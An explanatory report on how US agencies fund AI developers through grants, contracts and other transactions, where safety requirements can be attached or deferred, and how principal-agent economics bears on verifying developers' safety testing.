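# Government funding of AI developers and the safety requirements attached to it

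## How public money reaches AI developers, and what rules come with it

Governments pay artificial intelligence (AI) developers by funding research, buying finished products for their own staff, and signing negotiated agreements that are neither grants nor ordinary purchases. In each case, the paying agency can ask for safety requirements, which are any funding terms meant to limit harm from an AI system. Examples include testing a system before it goes into use, limiting what people may use it for, and reporting when something goes wrong. What an agency can ask for, and what it can do if the developer does not deliver, depends largely on the legal form of the funding, called the funding instrument.

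Contract terms are especially important in the United States because agencies and companies have used them to settle questions that legislation leaves open. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the result "regulation by contract," in which the rules on military AI increasingly come from agreements between the government and one vendor at a time and bind only the parties who signed. In *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, Whitford (2026) describes federal contracts as the Trump administration's current means of influence over frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The developer usually knows far more about its model than the agency does, so the outcome depends heavily on what the agency thinks to ask for and when.

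### The four instruments

Congress distinguishes three of the instruments by their purpose and by the agency's expected involvement. Under the U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), sections 6303 to 6305 of title 31, an executive agency uses a procurement contract when its principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when the principal purpose is to transfer something of value to a recipient who will carry out a public purpose authorised by federal law, and the agency expects no substantial involvement in the work. If it does expect substantial involvement, it uses a cooperative agreement instead.

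A university team that receives money to study why language models fail under attack would normally hold a grant. If the agency's own scientists help to design the experiments, the team would hold a cooperative agreement instead. A company that licenses a chatbot to the agency's staff does so under a procurement contract. But an agency may also use a procurement contract whenever it decides that one is appropriate in a specific instance, and it might do so for research to get the stronger controls that come with a purchase.

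Those controls are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for federal purchases. The Department of Defense adds its own supplement. The FAR provides standard clauses and remedies, so the parties have a procedure for disputes even if neither side negotiated one.

The fourth instrument, the other transaction (OT), is an agreement that is not a FAR contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement, and the parties negotiate most of its terms. NASA pioneered the form after its founding act of 1958, according to the *Other Transactions Guide* (OUSD (A&S), 2023), the handbook of the Pentagon's acquisition office, and Congress gave the Defense Department OT authority for research in 1989 and for prototypes a few years later. Much of ordinary procurement law does not apply to OTs. A presentation from the Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC, 2025) lists the exempted rules,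 which include the FAR, its defence supplement, the Competition in Contracting Act, the Contract Disputes Act and the statutes on patents and technical data. The department gives up these protections to attract small and nontraditional firms that might otherwise not deal with it at all, as slides from one of its offices explain (OLDCC, 2024).

Two statutes govern the Defense Department's other transactions (OTs). The first, section 4021 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers basic, applied and advanced research. It may be used by the secretaries of the military departments and by the Secretary of Defense, acting through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Defense Innovation Unit or another body the Secretary designates. Under section 4021, the government should, as far as practicable, contribute no more money than the other parties do.

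Section 4022, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, is the more important one for AI developers. The directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit, the military secretaries and other designated officials may use it for projects directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective or improving its systems. A prototype can be "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so a chatbot already sold to the public can count as one when the department tries it on military work. The department's 2025 agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a prototype OT of this kind.

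An official may sign a prototype OT only if one of four conditions holds:

- at least one nontraditional defence contractor (roughly, a firm that does not usually do defence work) or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent;
- all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
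- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

All four entry rules concern who takes part, who pays and how the deal is structured, not whether the technology is safe. Officials are free to add a safety condition, but nothing in the rules prompts them to.

Some civilian agencies can use other transactions (OTs) more freely than the Pentagon. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), written for the research organisation MITRE, lists the Commerce Department, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Aviation Administration among the agencies that can sign OTs that need not involve research or prototypes.

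### The move towards other transactions

OTs became more central to defense contracting in 2025. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them the default way to award work under the Defense Department's software acquisition pathway, and an April executive order set a general preference for them. A November memorandum announced that the department would soon mandate OTs and other non-FAR methods whenever feasible, according to *The Rise of OTA in Defense Contracting, Part 5*, a commentary by the law firm PilieroMazza. Kwastel and Murphy observe that the 2025 directives are all meant to have the commercial sector bear as much as possible of the cost of developing and testing new technology. This matters for safety because a developer that pays for its own tests will usually also design them and hold the results.

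The legal basis is less firm than the policy. The department's regulations still limit prototype OTs to projects relevant to weapons or weapon systems, although Congress has since widened the statute. In *Telesto Group v. United States*, a dispute over an Army business system, the Court of Federal Claims remarked in a footnote that the award might have been open to challenge on this ground, but it did not decide the issue because the plaintiff had not raised it. A rival bidder could presumably make this argument against an OT for office AI tools. Kwastel and Murphy want the department to rescind the regulations and Congress to authorise OTs for purely commercial purchases that involve no prototype.

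The FAR is shrinking. The Department of Defense's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 37* quotes the current overhaul's stated principle that the rulebook should hold only provisions "required by statute or essential to sound procurement". The department put 31 deviations from the old text into effect on 1 February 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow during the year, according to HKA's *U.S. Department of War Memo*. A safety clause that no statute requires would have to qualify as essential to sound procurement, and officials could easily disagree about whether it does.

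### How a prototype becomes a production contract

A prototype OT begins with a problem statement. The OUSD (A&S) handbook advises agencies to keep it short and avoid onerous requirements. For Global Hawk, an unmanned aircraft and the department's first prototype OT, DARPA issued a two-page description of an aircraft that could reach 60,000 feet, stay up for 24 hours, and cost no more than $10 million. A short statement leaves companies free to propose solutions the agency had not imagined, but bidders will not price or plan for a safety requirement unless the statement includes it.

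The agency then advertises for proposals on the government's procurement portal, or anywhere else suitable companies might look, and chooses among those it receives. The Competition in Contracting Act does not apply, but section 4022 still requires the agency to use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable".

An agreements officer, the official with power to bind the government, negotiates the terms with the chosen company. The handbook warns these officers against copying earlier agreements or templates and makes them responsible for terms that fit each project's risks. Larger projects need approval from more senior officials. If the department expects to spend more than $100 million and up to $500 million, including options, the head of the contracting activity (or the director, at DARPA and a few other agencies) must find in writing that the OT is essential to the project's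 success. Above $500 million, the senior procurement executive or agency director must find the OT essential to critical national security objectives, and the defence committees of Congress get 30 days' notice.

Work usually proceeds in phases, and the parties may amend the agreement along the way. According to the handbook, agencies should expect to revise a project's technical goals or measures of success between phases. Many FAR contracts let the government order certain changes without the developer's consent. Under an OT, it can do so only if the agreement gives it that power.

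The last stage is production. Prototype OTs attract companies because section 4022 lets the department award a follow-on production contract or OT without a new competition, provided that it chose the prototype's participants through competitive procedures and they successfully completed the prototype. Since a change in the law at the end of 2022, the department may do this even if the original request for proposals gave no notice of a follow-on, and the Department of Defense (2023) amended its procurement rules to match. The follow-on may cover "continued or expanded use" of the prototype's results. If the department expects to spend more than $100 million on the follow-on, a senior official must justify the award in writing and notify Congress when it is made, but need not do so in advance.

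Under the department's policy, a prototype is "successfully completed" if the company met the key technical goals, satisfied the measures of success in the agreement, or achieved a particularly favourable or unexpected result that justifies moving to production. Any one of these is enough, and the last is very open. On a plain reading, a developer could miss a safety measure in the agreement and the department could still call the prototype a success because it did something else well.

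In the handbook's example of a good outcome, the Air Force wanted to replace a handwritten whiteboard that an operations centre used to schedule aerial refuelling. The Defense Innovation Unit, working through an Army contracting office, went from proposal to award of a prototype OT in only 129 days. After the team had built and deployed four applications, the Air Force declared success and in May 2018 signed its own production OT, which spread the method and the software licences to more teams. Because a different office signed this second agreement, that office would have had to deal with any safety question the first one left open.

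### Where a safety requirement can enter, and what it means to defer one

Safety requirements come in five kinds. An agency can ask for tests, such as having an outside evaluator try to get weapons instructions out of a model before staff use it. A contract can contain use restrictions, which forbid certain uses of the model and usually come from the developer. The opposite is an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's own policy forbids. Security terms protect the model and the government's data from theft and tampering, and a supplier that lies about meeting them risks liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Reporting terms require the developer to tell the agency about incidents or changes to the model. Finally, some terms govern how the model behaves, such as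 which requests it refuses.

An agency can impose any of these requirements at six points. It can make the requirement a condition of eligibility to bid, write it into the award, or attach it to a milestone payment, so that the developer is paid an instalment only after delivering, say, a test report. It can also add the requirement by amendment. If the agency holds an option, which is a right to buy more or extend the work on terms fixed in advance, it can decline to exercise the option until the developer complies. Finally, it can put the requirement into the follow-on contract. Deferral means leaving a safety requirement to a later milestone, amendment, plan or contract instead of settling it at award. Deferral can be partial and easy to miss. For example, an agreement that requires a safety plan within ninety days, without specifying what it must contain, defers the substance of the plan.

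Agencies have good reasons to defer writing tests. At award, an agency may not know how its staff will use the system, and the developer may replace the model several times during a two-year agreement, so a test written at the start could be pointless before the agreement ends. The handbook's advice to revise measures of success between phases makes sense for the same reason.

An agency that defers safety requirements until after award loses bargaining power. Before award it can choose among several companies, any of which might accept a demanding test to win the work, but afterward it has only one. By the time of the follow-on, its staff may have built their routines around that company's model, and the agency can avoid a new competition only by staying with the same company. It can still leave, but leaving has become much harder. Milestone payments keep some pressure on the company while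 money is still outstanding, but section 4021 permits payment in advance, and an agency that pays in advance has nothing left to withhold. Deferral is risky for the developer as well. A company that signs without a firm use restriction, expecting to settle it later, may find that the agency has become much less willing to accept one and that the service is already in daily use.

An agency that wants to defer some requirements without losing its leverage would arguably do best to decide, when it awards the funding, who will run the later test and what happens if the model fails. Deferring the technical details is much less risky.

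### What each side can do when the other breaks a term

Under a FAR contract, the government can terminate for convenience, which means ending the contract without alleging fault. It can also terminate for default when the contractor fails to perform, as the Defense Department did in 1991 with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas's contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft. It can refuse to pay for work that does not meet the contract's terms.

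The Contract Disputes Act is the contractor's main protection. A contractor with a grievance submits a claim to the contracting officer, whose decision is final unless the contractor appeals in time. The contractor normally has to keep working until the dispute is resolved. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Act allows agencies to include a clause requiring this, and that Defense Department contracts under the FAR must include one, which says the contractor "shall proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute ends. The usual remedy for a successful claim is money.

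This leaves a developer that believes the government is misusing its model in a weak position. The best-known example is Project Maven, under which Google wrote software to identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the contract. Google did not, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to. If the standard clause applied, stopping work would probably have put Google in material breach. It would also have damaged the performance record that agencies consult before awarding later contracts. Google completed the work and then declined to seek the follow-on contract. A developer can leave most easily when one contract ends and before it agrees to the next, which is also when an agency can impose new terms.

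None of this applies automatically to an OT. The Contract Disputes Act covers FAR contracts but not OTs, so termination rights, dispute procedures and any duty to keep working exist only if the parties wrote them in. Tillipman notes that the parties may copy the procedures of the Act or the FAR but do not have to. A developer with enough bargaining power could negotiate a right to suspend service if the government exceeds a stated limit, which the standard FAR clause would not give it, and an agency could likewise negotiate the right to halt payment or demand a retest whenever the model changes. If the parties are in a hurry, the agreement could include neither right. Outsiders cannot tell which terms were agreed without reading the agreement.

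Tillipman doubts that such remedies do much for safety. A ruling that comes months or years after a contested use cannot prevent that use, and termination withdraws the technology altogether without undoing what has already happened. She thinks enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls the vendor can keep over a deployed model. That seems right for use restrictions, since a single bad use may cause all the harm the restriction was meant to prevent. It is less clearly right for tests and reports, because an agency that withholds an instalment can still get the document it is owed before anyone relies on the system.

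Grants have their own remedies, set out chiefly in the government-wide rules for federal awards. An agency can withhold payment, disallow particular costs, or suspend or end the award. These remedies work reasonably well against a laboratory that needs the next instalment, but much less well against a company for which the grant is a negligible sum.

### Who can look inside

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the breach. An OT under section 4022 that pays more than $5 million must normally allow the Comptroller General, who heads the congressional audit office, to examine the records of the parties and of any other entity that helps perform the work. This right does not extend to testing a model, and it lapses three years after the final payment. A large exception covers companies that signed no other agreement giving the government audit access in the preceding year, including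 the newcomers that OTs are meant to attract. The head of the contracting activity can also waive the requirement for other companies after notifying Congress.

The public sees less of OTs than of FAR contracts. Neither section 4021 nor section 4022 requires the department to publish an OT's terms. For five years, section 4021 also exempts proposals from release under the Freedom of Information Act, along with business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence. Since officials use section 4022 "under the authority of section 4021", the exemption appears to cover prototype proposals as well. FAR contracts are not fully public either. Google's Maven contract is not publicly available, and agencies' assessments of contractors' performance are exempt from release.

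### When the developer is not the contractor

AI developers often supply the government through another company and may have no government contract of their own. An integrator, which builds larger systems out of other firms' products, may hold the government contract and license the model from the developer. A cloud provider may resell access to the model along with its other services.

The safety terms are then split between the government's contract with the integrator and the developer's licence to the integrator, which need not match. The government and the developer can each enforce their own agreement against the integrator, including any use restrictions in the licence, but neither has a contractual claim on the other unless somebody has arranged one. An agency that wants a test report or an incident notice from the developer has to make the integrator pass on that obligation. If the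 developer wants its restrictions to bind soldiers or analysts, it has to get the integrator to include them in its contract with the government, which may not accept them.

A developer can supply the military both directly and through an integrator. Anthropic had its direct OT with the department, and Claude also ran on classified networks inside Maven Smart System, a product of the data company Palantir. Tillipman points out that in such cases the developer's direct agreement may not fully determine how the military uses the model in the field, because a separate commercial agreement with the integrator may govern that use.

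| Instrument | Default rules | Room to negotiate | Public disclosure | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Title 31 definitions and government-wide award rules; no substantial agency involvement | Limited; the agency sets most conditions | Recipient and amount; seldom the full terms | Withheld payment, disallowed costs, suspension or termination |
| Cooperative agreement | As for a grant, but with substantial agency involvement | Somewhat more, because the parties must agree on the agency's role | As for a grant | As for a grant |
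| Procurement contract | FAR and agency supplements | Moderate; standard clauses fill the gaps | Basic award data; performance assessments exempt from release | Termination for convenience or default, withheld payment, Contract Disputes Act |
| Other transaction (Defense Department) | Sections 4021 and 4022 of title 10; no FAR | Wide; almost every term is open | No duty in sections 4021 and 4022 to publish the terms; proposals exempt from release for five years | Whatever the parties wrote in; no Contract Disputes Act |
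| Sale through an integrator or reseller | The integrator's government contract plus a private licence | Depends on two separate negotiations | Licence normally private | Each party can act only against the one it signed with |

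## What a funder cannot see, and how that changes the developer's safety work

A developer decides how thoroughly to test its model before an agency's staff start using it, and the agency learns about that testing mostly from the developer. This creates an information gap between what the developer knows about its model and safety work and what the funder can find out. Economists study such gaps as principal-agent problems, in which a principal (here the funder) pays an agent (here the developer) to do something the principal cannot fully observe. The classic papers are about repairmen, teachers, public utilities and prisons, but most of their reasoning applies to any supplier whose care is hard to see.

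A funder may not be able to see how much effort the developer puts into safety. Economists call this hidden action, and they call the problem it creates moral hazard. The funder may also be unable to tell, before the award, whether the developer is careful or careless. This is a hidden type, and it leads to adverse selection, in which the terms on offer attract careless developers. Even if the funder sees everything, its contract may not cover what went wrong, or the funder may be unable to prove the fault in court. Economists call such contracts incomplete.

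### A worked example

Suppose a piece of safety work, such as two months of trying to make a model leak confidential files, costs the developer $10 million. (All figures here are invented.) The work reduces the chance of a serious failure once the model is in use from 20% to 5%. A failure costs the public $200 million and costs the developer $20 million in repairs and lost business.

The testing costs 10 and lowers the chance of failure by 15 percentage points, which reduces total expected losses by 0.15 × 220 = 33. But the developer's own expected losses fall by only 0.15 × 20 = 3. It would lose 7 by testing, so it skips the work. If the funder cannot observe the testing, the developer will probably give it the same assurances either way.

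The funder could try to make the developer pay for failures. Suppose that it holds back a payment B and keeps the money if the model fails. It can do so only if it finds out about the failure before the payment is due, which happens with probability q. The developer will then do the work if

0.15 × (20 + qB) ≥ 10,

which requires qB to be at least about 47. If the funder always finds out in time, it must hold back about 47. If it finds out only 40% of the time, it must hold back about 117. And if it has only 100 left to withhold, it must catch at least 47% of failures.

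That could be difficult, because a failure may come to light a year after the last instalment or look like a mistake by the user. If the agency paid in advance, B is zero however good its monitoring is.

In theory, if the developer does not mind risk, the funder can solve this simply by making it bear the whole loss. A developer that had to cover the public's loss of 200 as well as its own 20 would weigh the full 33 against the cost of 10. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, and the worst AI failures could cost far more than any one contract is worth. A small company would also want a higher price for carrying so much risk.

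### Paying on outcomes or inspecting the work

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how a principal should pay an agent whose effort it cannot see. The principal observes an outcome x but not the effort a, and it chooses a payment rule s(x). The rule has to leave the agent at least as well off as it would be elsewhere, and the agent will respond with whatever effort suits it best. Within limits set by what each side can afford to pay, the best rule satisfies

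G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x, a) / f(x, a).

G and U are the two sides' utility functions for money, f is the probability density of the outcome given the effort, and fₐ is the rate at which that density changes with effort. λ and μ are the multipliers on the two constraints. If μ were zero, the rule would share risk optimally. Holmstrom proves that μ is positive, so pay must also depend on fₐ/f, which measures how strongly the outcome suggests that the agent did or did not make the agreed effort.

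In the worked example, a failure is four times as likely when a developer skips the safety work as when it does the work carefully, so a failure is fairly strong evidence of carelessness. The absence of a failure is very weak evidence of care, because 80% of developers that skip the work also avoid one. Since most developers have no failure, a funder that watches only outcomes will usually learn almost nothing about how careful a developer was.

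Holmstrom's main result is that when both sides can observe a further signal, y, a contract that uses it can make both of them better off if, and only if, y carries information about effort that the outcome does not already carry. (Formally, y is worthless when the joint density factors as f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a), so that x is a sufficient statistic.) Even an extremely noisy signal can be worth having, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. The result largely holds if the agent learns something about the difficulty of the job after signing but before choosing its effort. This is realistic for AI, since a developer may discover only after training how hard a model is to make safe.

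An inspection provides such a signal. Suppose an inspector examines the developer's testing before the final payment, and the funder withholds the same 100 if the inspector finds that the developer skipped the work. Skipping gains the developer 7, so a 7% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. When the funder withheld the money only after failures, it had to catch 47% of them. Inspection does better because it checks the work directly, whereas skipping the work adds only 15 points to the chance of a failure. Even if the funder caught every failure, skipping would raise the developer's expected penalty by only 15.

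The advantage grows when failures are rarer and worse. The table compares the original example with a second one, in which the same work cuts the chance of failure from 3% to 1% and a failure costs the public 2,000.

| | Original example | Rarer, worse failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure without and with the work | 20% and 5% | 3% and 1% |
| Cost of a failure to the public | 200 | 2,000 |
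| Expected saving to everyone, for a cost of 10 | 33 | about 40 |
| Expected saving to the developer | 3 | 0.4 |
| Payment to withhold after failure, if the funder sees every failure | about 47 | 480 |
| Chance of catching skipped work that deters it, with 100 at stake | 7% | about 10% |

When the failure is rarer, withholding 100 after it happens cannot restore the developer's incentive, even if the funder sees everything, but inspection needs to be only slightly better than before. The failures that worry people most about advanced AI are rare and severe, so this is a strong argument for examining the work rather than waiting for results.

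Inspection costs money, and Holmstrom's result does not show how much a signal is worth. In the original example the work produces a net gain of 23, so an inspection costing more than that would not be worthwhile. But the funder need not inspect every contract. If a thorough inspection catches 70% of skipped work, inspecting one contract in ten at random gives the required 7% chance of catching it. Holmstrom points out that if the check is precise and penalties can be high, the chance of checking can be as low as the funder likes. In practice, the funder can take away only so much, which again limits how rarely it can inspect.

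A funder can save money by investigating only after something has gone wrong. Holmstrom gives the example of a repairman who is responsible for only some of a machine's components. If the owner can find out which component broke, the best contract pays the repairman more when the fault was outside his control. An incident investigation could likewise show whether an AI developer was at fault. The developer should arguably keep its payment if the agency's own staff switched off a safeguard.

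The two methods also work well together. Suppose the funder sees only 40% of failures and has 100 to withhold, which was not quite enough to get the developer to do the safety work. The developer will do it if the funder adds an inspection that catches skipped work just over 1% of the time, independently of whether the model fails. That inspection would have almost no effect on its own.

All of this assumes that the inspector can recognise good safety work. An inspector who sometimes fails good work weakens the developer's reason to do it, so the incentive depends on how much more likely the inspector is to fail skipped work than good work. In the original example, the difference must be at least seven percentage points. An inspector who fails half of all cases, whether the work was done or skipped, provides no incentive at all. Inspectors also need access, and how much outside testers get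 depends on arrangements such as the voluntary agreements under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests developers' models.

### Measured and unmeasured safety work

An inspector who is unsure how to judge safety work will be tempted to check whatever is easiest to check. This temptation is a central difficulty in models of people with many tasks. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes how his research moved to these models from narrow models of performance pay. The best-known multitask model is in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991).

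Holmstrom and Milgrom start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to teach the tested basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who passed answers to her pupils in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A developer that trained its model on the questions in a safety test would be doing much the same thing.

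In their model, effort on one task can make effort on another more costly to the agent, for instance because both compete for the same hours. Suppose that the principal can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all. If the best arrangement involves some of both, their formula for the reward per unit of the first task reduces to

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ · (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively, is worth to the principal. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the agent's cost function, is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. So the right reward is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces.

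For example, an agency might reward a developer for its score on a fixed set of dangerous requests that the model should refuse. The unmeasured task is the open-ended search for failures nobody has thought of yet. If an hour on the fixed test is worth 1, an hour of search is worth 2, and each hour on the test takes half an hour away from the search, then the best reward for the test score is zero. If an hour of search were worth more than 2, the agency should penalise a high score, or at least stop paying for one. But if software built for the test makes the search easier, the reward should go up.

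Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a home contractor whose timeliness can be measured but whose courtesy and attention to detail cannot. If the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured side, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for timeliness, even if the contractor does not mind risk. But the proof assumes that the contractor will put in some effort without being rewarded for it. That assumption would fit a developer whose safety staff care about the work and have time to do it, but not the developer in the worked example, which would skip the work under a fixed fee because it would have no incentive to do it.

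The paper suggests that a funder could also weaken the reward for whatever competes with safety work, since an agent will do more of one task if the alternative pays less. An agency that offers a bonus for early delivery might get more testing by dropping the bonus than by adding a safety score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that it is best to give easily measured tasks to one agent and hard-to-measure tasks to another. The agency could pay the developer for working features and hire a separate evaluator on a flat fee to search for failures. That would stop the developer's deadline from reducing the evaluator's time, though the evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation.

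### When the contract cannot describe the work

Better observation does not solve every problem. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) assumes that the government and its contractor can both see exactly what is happening, but cannot prove it to an outsider and could not have foreseen every contingency when they signed. No enforceable contract therefore covers what happens. The paper's main application is private prisons, where a contractor may save money by hiring cheaper guards without breaching any term.

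The contractor in their model can put effort e into cutting costs. This saves c(e) but lowers the quality of the service by b(e). Taking the damage into account, the best level of effort is where

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1,

so that the last unit of effort, which costs 1, saves 1 after the damage has been subtracted. A private contractor keeps the saving and does not suffer the damage, so it continues until c′(e) = 1 and cuts too far. It also does too little to improve quality. The government will not pay for an improvement that the contract does not require unless the two sides negotiate a new price, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain equally. The contractor therefore bears all the effort of an improvement and gets half the benefit.

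An AI developer could be in the same position if its contract called for "appropriate safety testing". Suppose it replaces a team of human testers with an automated suite that is cheaper and finds fewer problems. If the agency's engineers notice and complain, the developer can reply that its testing is still appropriate, and the agency may have no contract term to enforce.

Hart and colleagues compare this with providing the service in-house. A government employee needs permission to cut costs and so has to take the damage into account. The employee also gets a smaller share of the benefit from good ideas, and so has fewer of them. In-house provision therefore works best when cost-cutting does a lot of damage and either improvements matter little or employees have good incentives to make them, while private contracting works best when the damage is small. In the model, private contractors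 are always cheaper, but their quality may be higher or lower.

Few agencies could build a frontier model themselves, but the result depends on who holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. An agency can negotiate for some of those rights without owning anything. An OT could require the agency's consent before the developer changes the model or reduces its testing. The developer would then have to bargain over each cut, and the terms would reflect the harm to the agency. But a developer that has to share the gains from every change will look for fewer improvements, as Hart and colleagues argue of public employees, and the ones it doesn't make could include improvements to safety.

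The case for such a consent right may be stronger than their results suggest. They assume that cutting costs never does more harm than it saves, although they acknowledge that it could. In the example, skipping the safety work saves 10 but causes 30 in expected damage to the public.

Competition among developers does not make the right unnecessary. Hart and colleagues show that private suppliers have exactly the right incentives if buyers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers at every level of quality. An agency comparing AI models can judge their speed and fluency within an afternoon, but it cannot judge the chance of a rare failure that way. Competition will therefore push developers hardest on the qualities that the agency can see.

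### Which developers take the deal

The developer can also refuse the contract. In the worked example, a contract with no safety term leaves it with expected failure costs of 4 (20% of 20), so it will accept any price that covers these and its ordinary expenses. If the funder always learns of failures and withholds 47 after any failure, the developer does the safety work, which costs 10. It also expects to lose 1 from failures and a little over 2 in withheld payments, so it needs a price about 9 higher than before. The higher price is worth paying because the public saves 30. But a funder that adds the condition without raising the price may find no developer willing to accept, particularly if government business is a small part of the company's revenue.

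Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, made a firm's freedom to refuse a contract part of the standard model of procurement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) gives the firm's cost as C = β − e, where β is how costly the job is for that firm and e is its effort to save money. The government sees C but not β or e, so when costs are low, it cannot tell whether the firm worked hard or would have had low costs anyway. The payment scheme has to make every type of firm willing to take part, give it a reason to make an effort, and lead it to choose the contract meant for its type.

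Tirole (2014) explains the solution in his Nobel lecture, *Market Failures and Public Policy*, using two familiar contracts. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses whatever the firm spends and adds a set amount, so the firm has little reason to economise. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm keeps everything it saves, so it works hard to cut costs. But the price must be high enough for a high-cost firm to accept, which leaves a low-cost firm with a large profit. Tirole's answer is to let the firm choose from a menu of contracts. Suppose one developer can build a system for 80 and another for 100, and the agency does not know which it faces. A fixed price of 100 would give the first developer a profit of 20. If the agency offers a choice between a fixed price of 85 and reimbursement at cost, the first developer takes the fixed price and the second takes the reimbursement.

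Safety makes the menu riskier, because a low bid may come from an efficient developer or from one that plans to skip the testing. Tirole warns that firms responsible for their own costs have a reason to skimp on quality, so strong cost incentives need closer monitoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite later work by Laffont and Tirole in which concerns about quality help explain why governments use cost-plus contracts. An agency could pay a fixed price for the system and reimburse the safety testing separately. In the worked example, the developer would then gain 3 by doing the testing but 10 by claiming the money without doing it, so the agency would still need the inspector.

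Careful developers are the most likely to leave when nobody checks. Suppose one developer always does the safety work and another never does. Without a safety term, the work and the remaining risk cost the careful developer 11, while the risk alone costs the careless one 4, so the careless developer can bid 7 lower. If the funder cannot tell them apart and offers both an allowance of 7.5 on top of ordinary expenses, the careful developer declines and the careless one accepts, even though everyone together would have been 23 better off with the careful one.

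Withholding money after failures changes who can bid lower. If the funder sees every failure, the careful developer expects to lose 5% of the sum at stake and the careless one 20%. Their total costs are equal when that sum is about 47, and above that the careful developer is cheaper. With 100 at stake, its costs come to 16 and the careless developer's to 24. Careful developers therefore start to win bids at the same penalty that gives a developer a reason to do the safety work.

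A careful developer can show its care without waiting for the funder to change the terms, by publishing its test results or letting an outsider examine its work. If the examination costs it 2 and the funder will pay at least 13 for proven care, disclosure is worthwhile. Once careful developers routinely disclose, a funder can reasonably suspect that those that do not are careless. But this works only if careless developers cannot cheaply make the same claim. Self-assessment, which many defence suppliers have used for their cybersecurity, is weak because it lets them do so. Disclosure also fails if the funder will not pay more for care, or if the results would reveal trade secrets.

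Thorough testing finds more faults. If a funder treats a long list of faults as the sign of a bad model, it penalizes careful developers for disclosing what they find and gives developers a reason not to look. A funder could avoid this by giving credit for the range and depth of the tests, and by asking what the developer did about the faults it found.

### When the funder wants speed

We have assumed so far that the funder wants what is best for the public, but an agency with a deadline may not. Suppose that only 50 of the 200 in public losses would fall on the agency and the rest on people outside it. The safety work is then worth 0.15 × 50 = 7.5 to the agency. If the work delays the system by two months and the agency values those months at 8, the agency would rather the developer skipped the work. An official in that position will either leave a demanding inspection out of the agreement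 or not read the report when it arrives.

Hart and colleagues consider a similar possibility, that lazy or corrupt officials may neglect to supervise the contractor, leave important terms unenforced, and write contracts that fail to protect the public. They count this as an argument against contracting out, because the contract locks the government into the bad arrangement. The argument is weaker for a short prototype agreement, unless the agency has come to depend on the model.

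Dependence also makes threats less believable. A developer that knows the agency needs its model every day may doubt that the agency will withhold 100 and risk an interruption, and a penalty the developer does not expect to pay has no effect on its testing. Tirole argues that strong incentives require a commitment that the authority will keep, which requires an independent regulator. His example is a regulator that gives in to public anger and takes back a firm's profits, but a funder that gives in to its own deadline weakens the incentive in much the same way. Tirole adds that the more a firm stands to gain, the more reason it has to win over its supervisor. The inspector in the worked example should therefore probably report to someone who does not share the agency's deadline and who can withhold the money without asking the agency.

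## US research grants: AI conditions and the precedent of biological safety

An agency that holds a grant competition first publishes a notice of funding opportunity (NOFO), which explains what the money is for, how judges will score applications and what the winners may not do. Agencies can rarely add rules once the funding has begun, so an agency that leaves a safety requirement out of the notice will usually have to wait until the next competition to add it.

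The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had this problem with a programme that paid for security cameras in public housing. Some housing officials used the cameras' facial recognition to track tenants and the recordings to justify evictions. Members of Congress demanded that HUD intervene, but the officials had broken no rule, because the grant terms did not ban facial recognition or limit the cameras to preventing crime. HUD could ban automated surveillance only in later grant competitions.

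### What grant notices require of AI

Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, tried to find out how often agencies plan ahead for this. They collected notices from Grants.gov, the government's central listing, in three rounds between September 2023 and January 2025. They kept programmes in which the agency chooses the winners, including cooperative agreements, and left out the defence and intelligence agencies. This left the full text of 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024.

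They then searched for 13 terms, such as "machine learning" and "foundation model", taken from memoranda on AI by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets government-wide grant rules. The search found 633 notices. They read these by hand and discarded those in which the term appeared only in boilerplate or described somebody else's AI. They sorted the remaining 407 by the purpose of the paragraphs around the term.

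| What the notice does | Number of notices |
|---|---|
| Funds research on AI or its applications | 124 |
| Suggests AI as a tool for the grant's other aims | 109 |
| Pays for education or training in AI | 108 |
| Expects an AI tool or something similar as a main result | 60 |
| Encourages partnerships with AI businesses | 6 |

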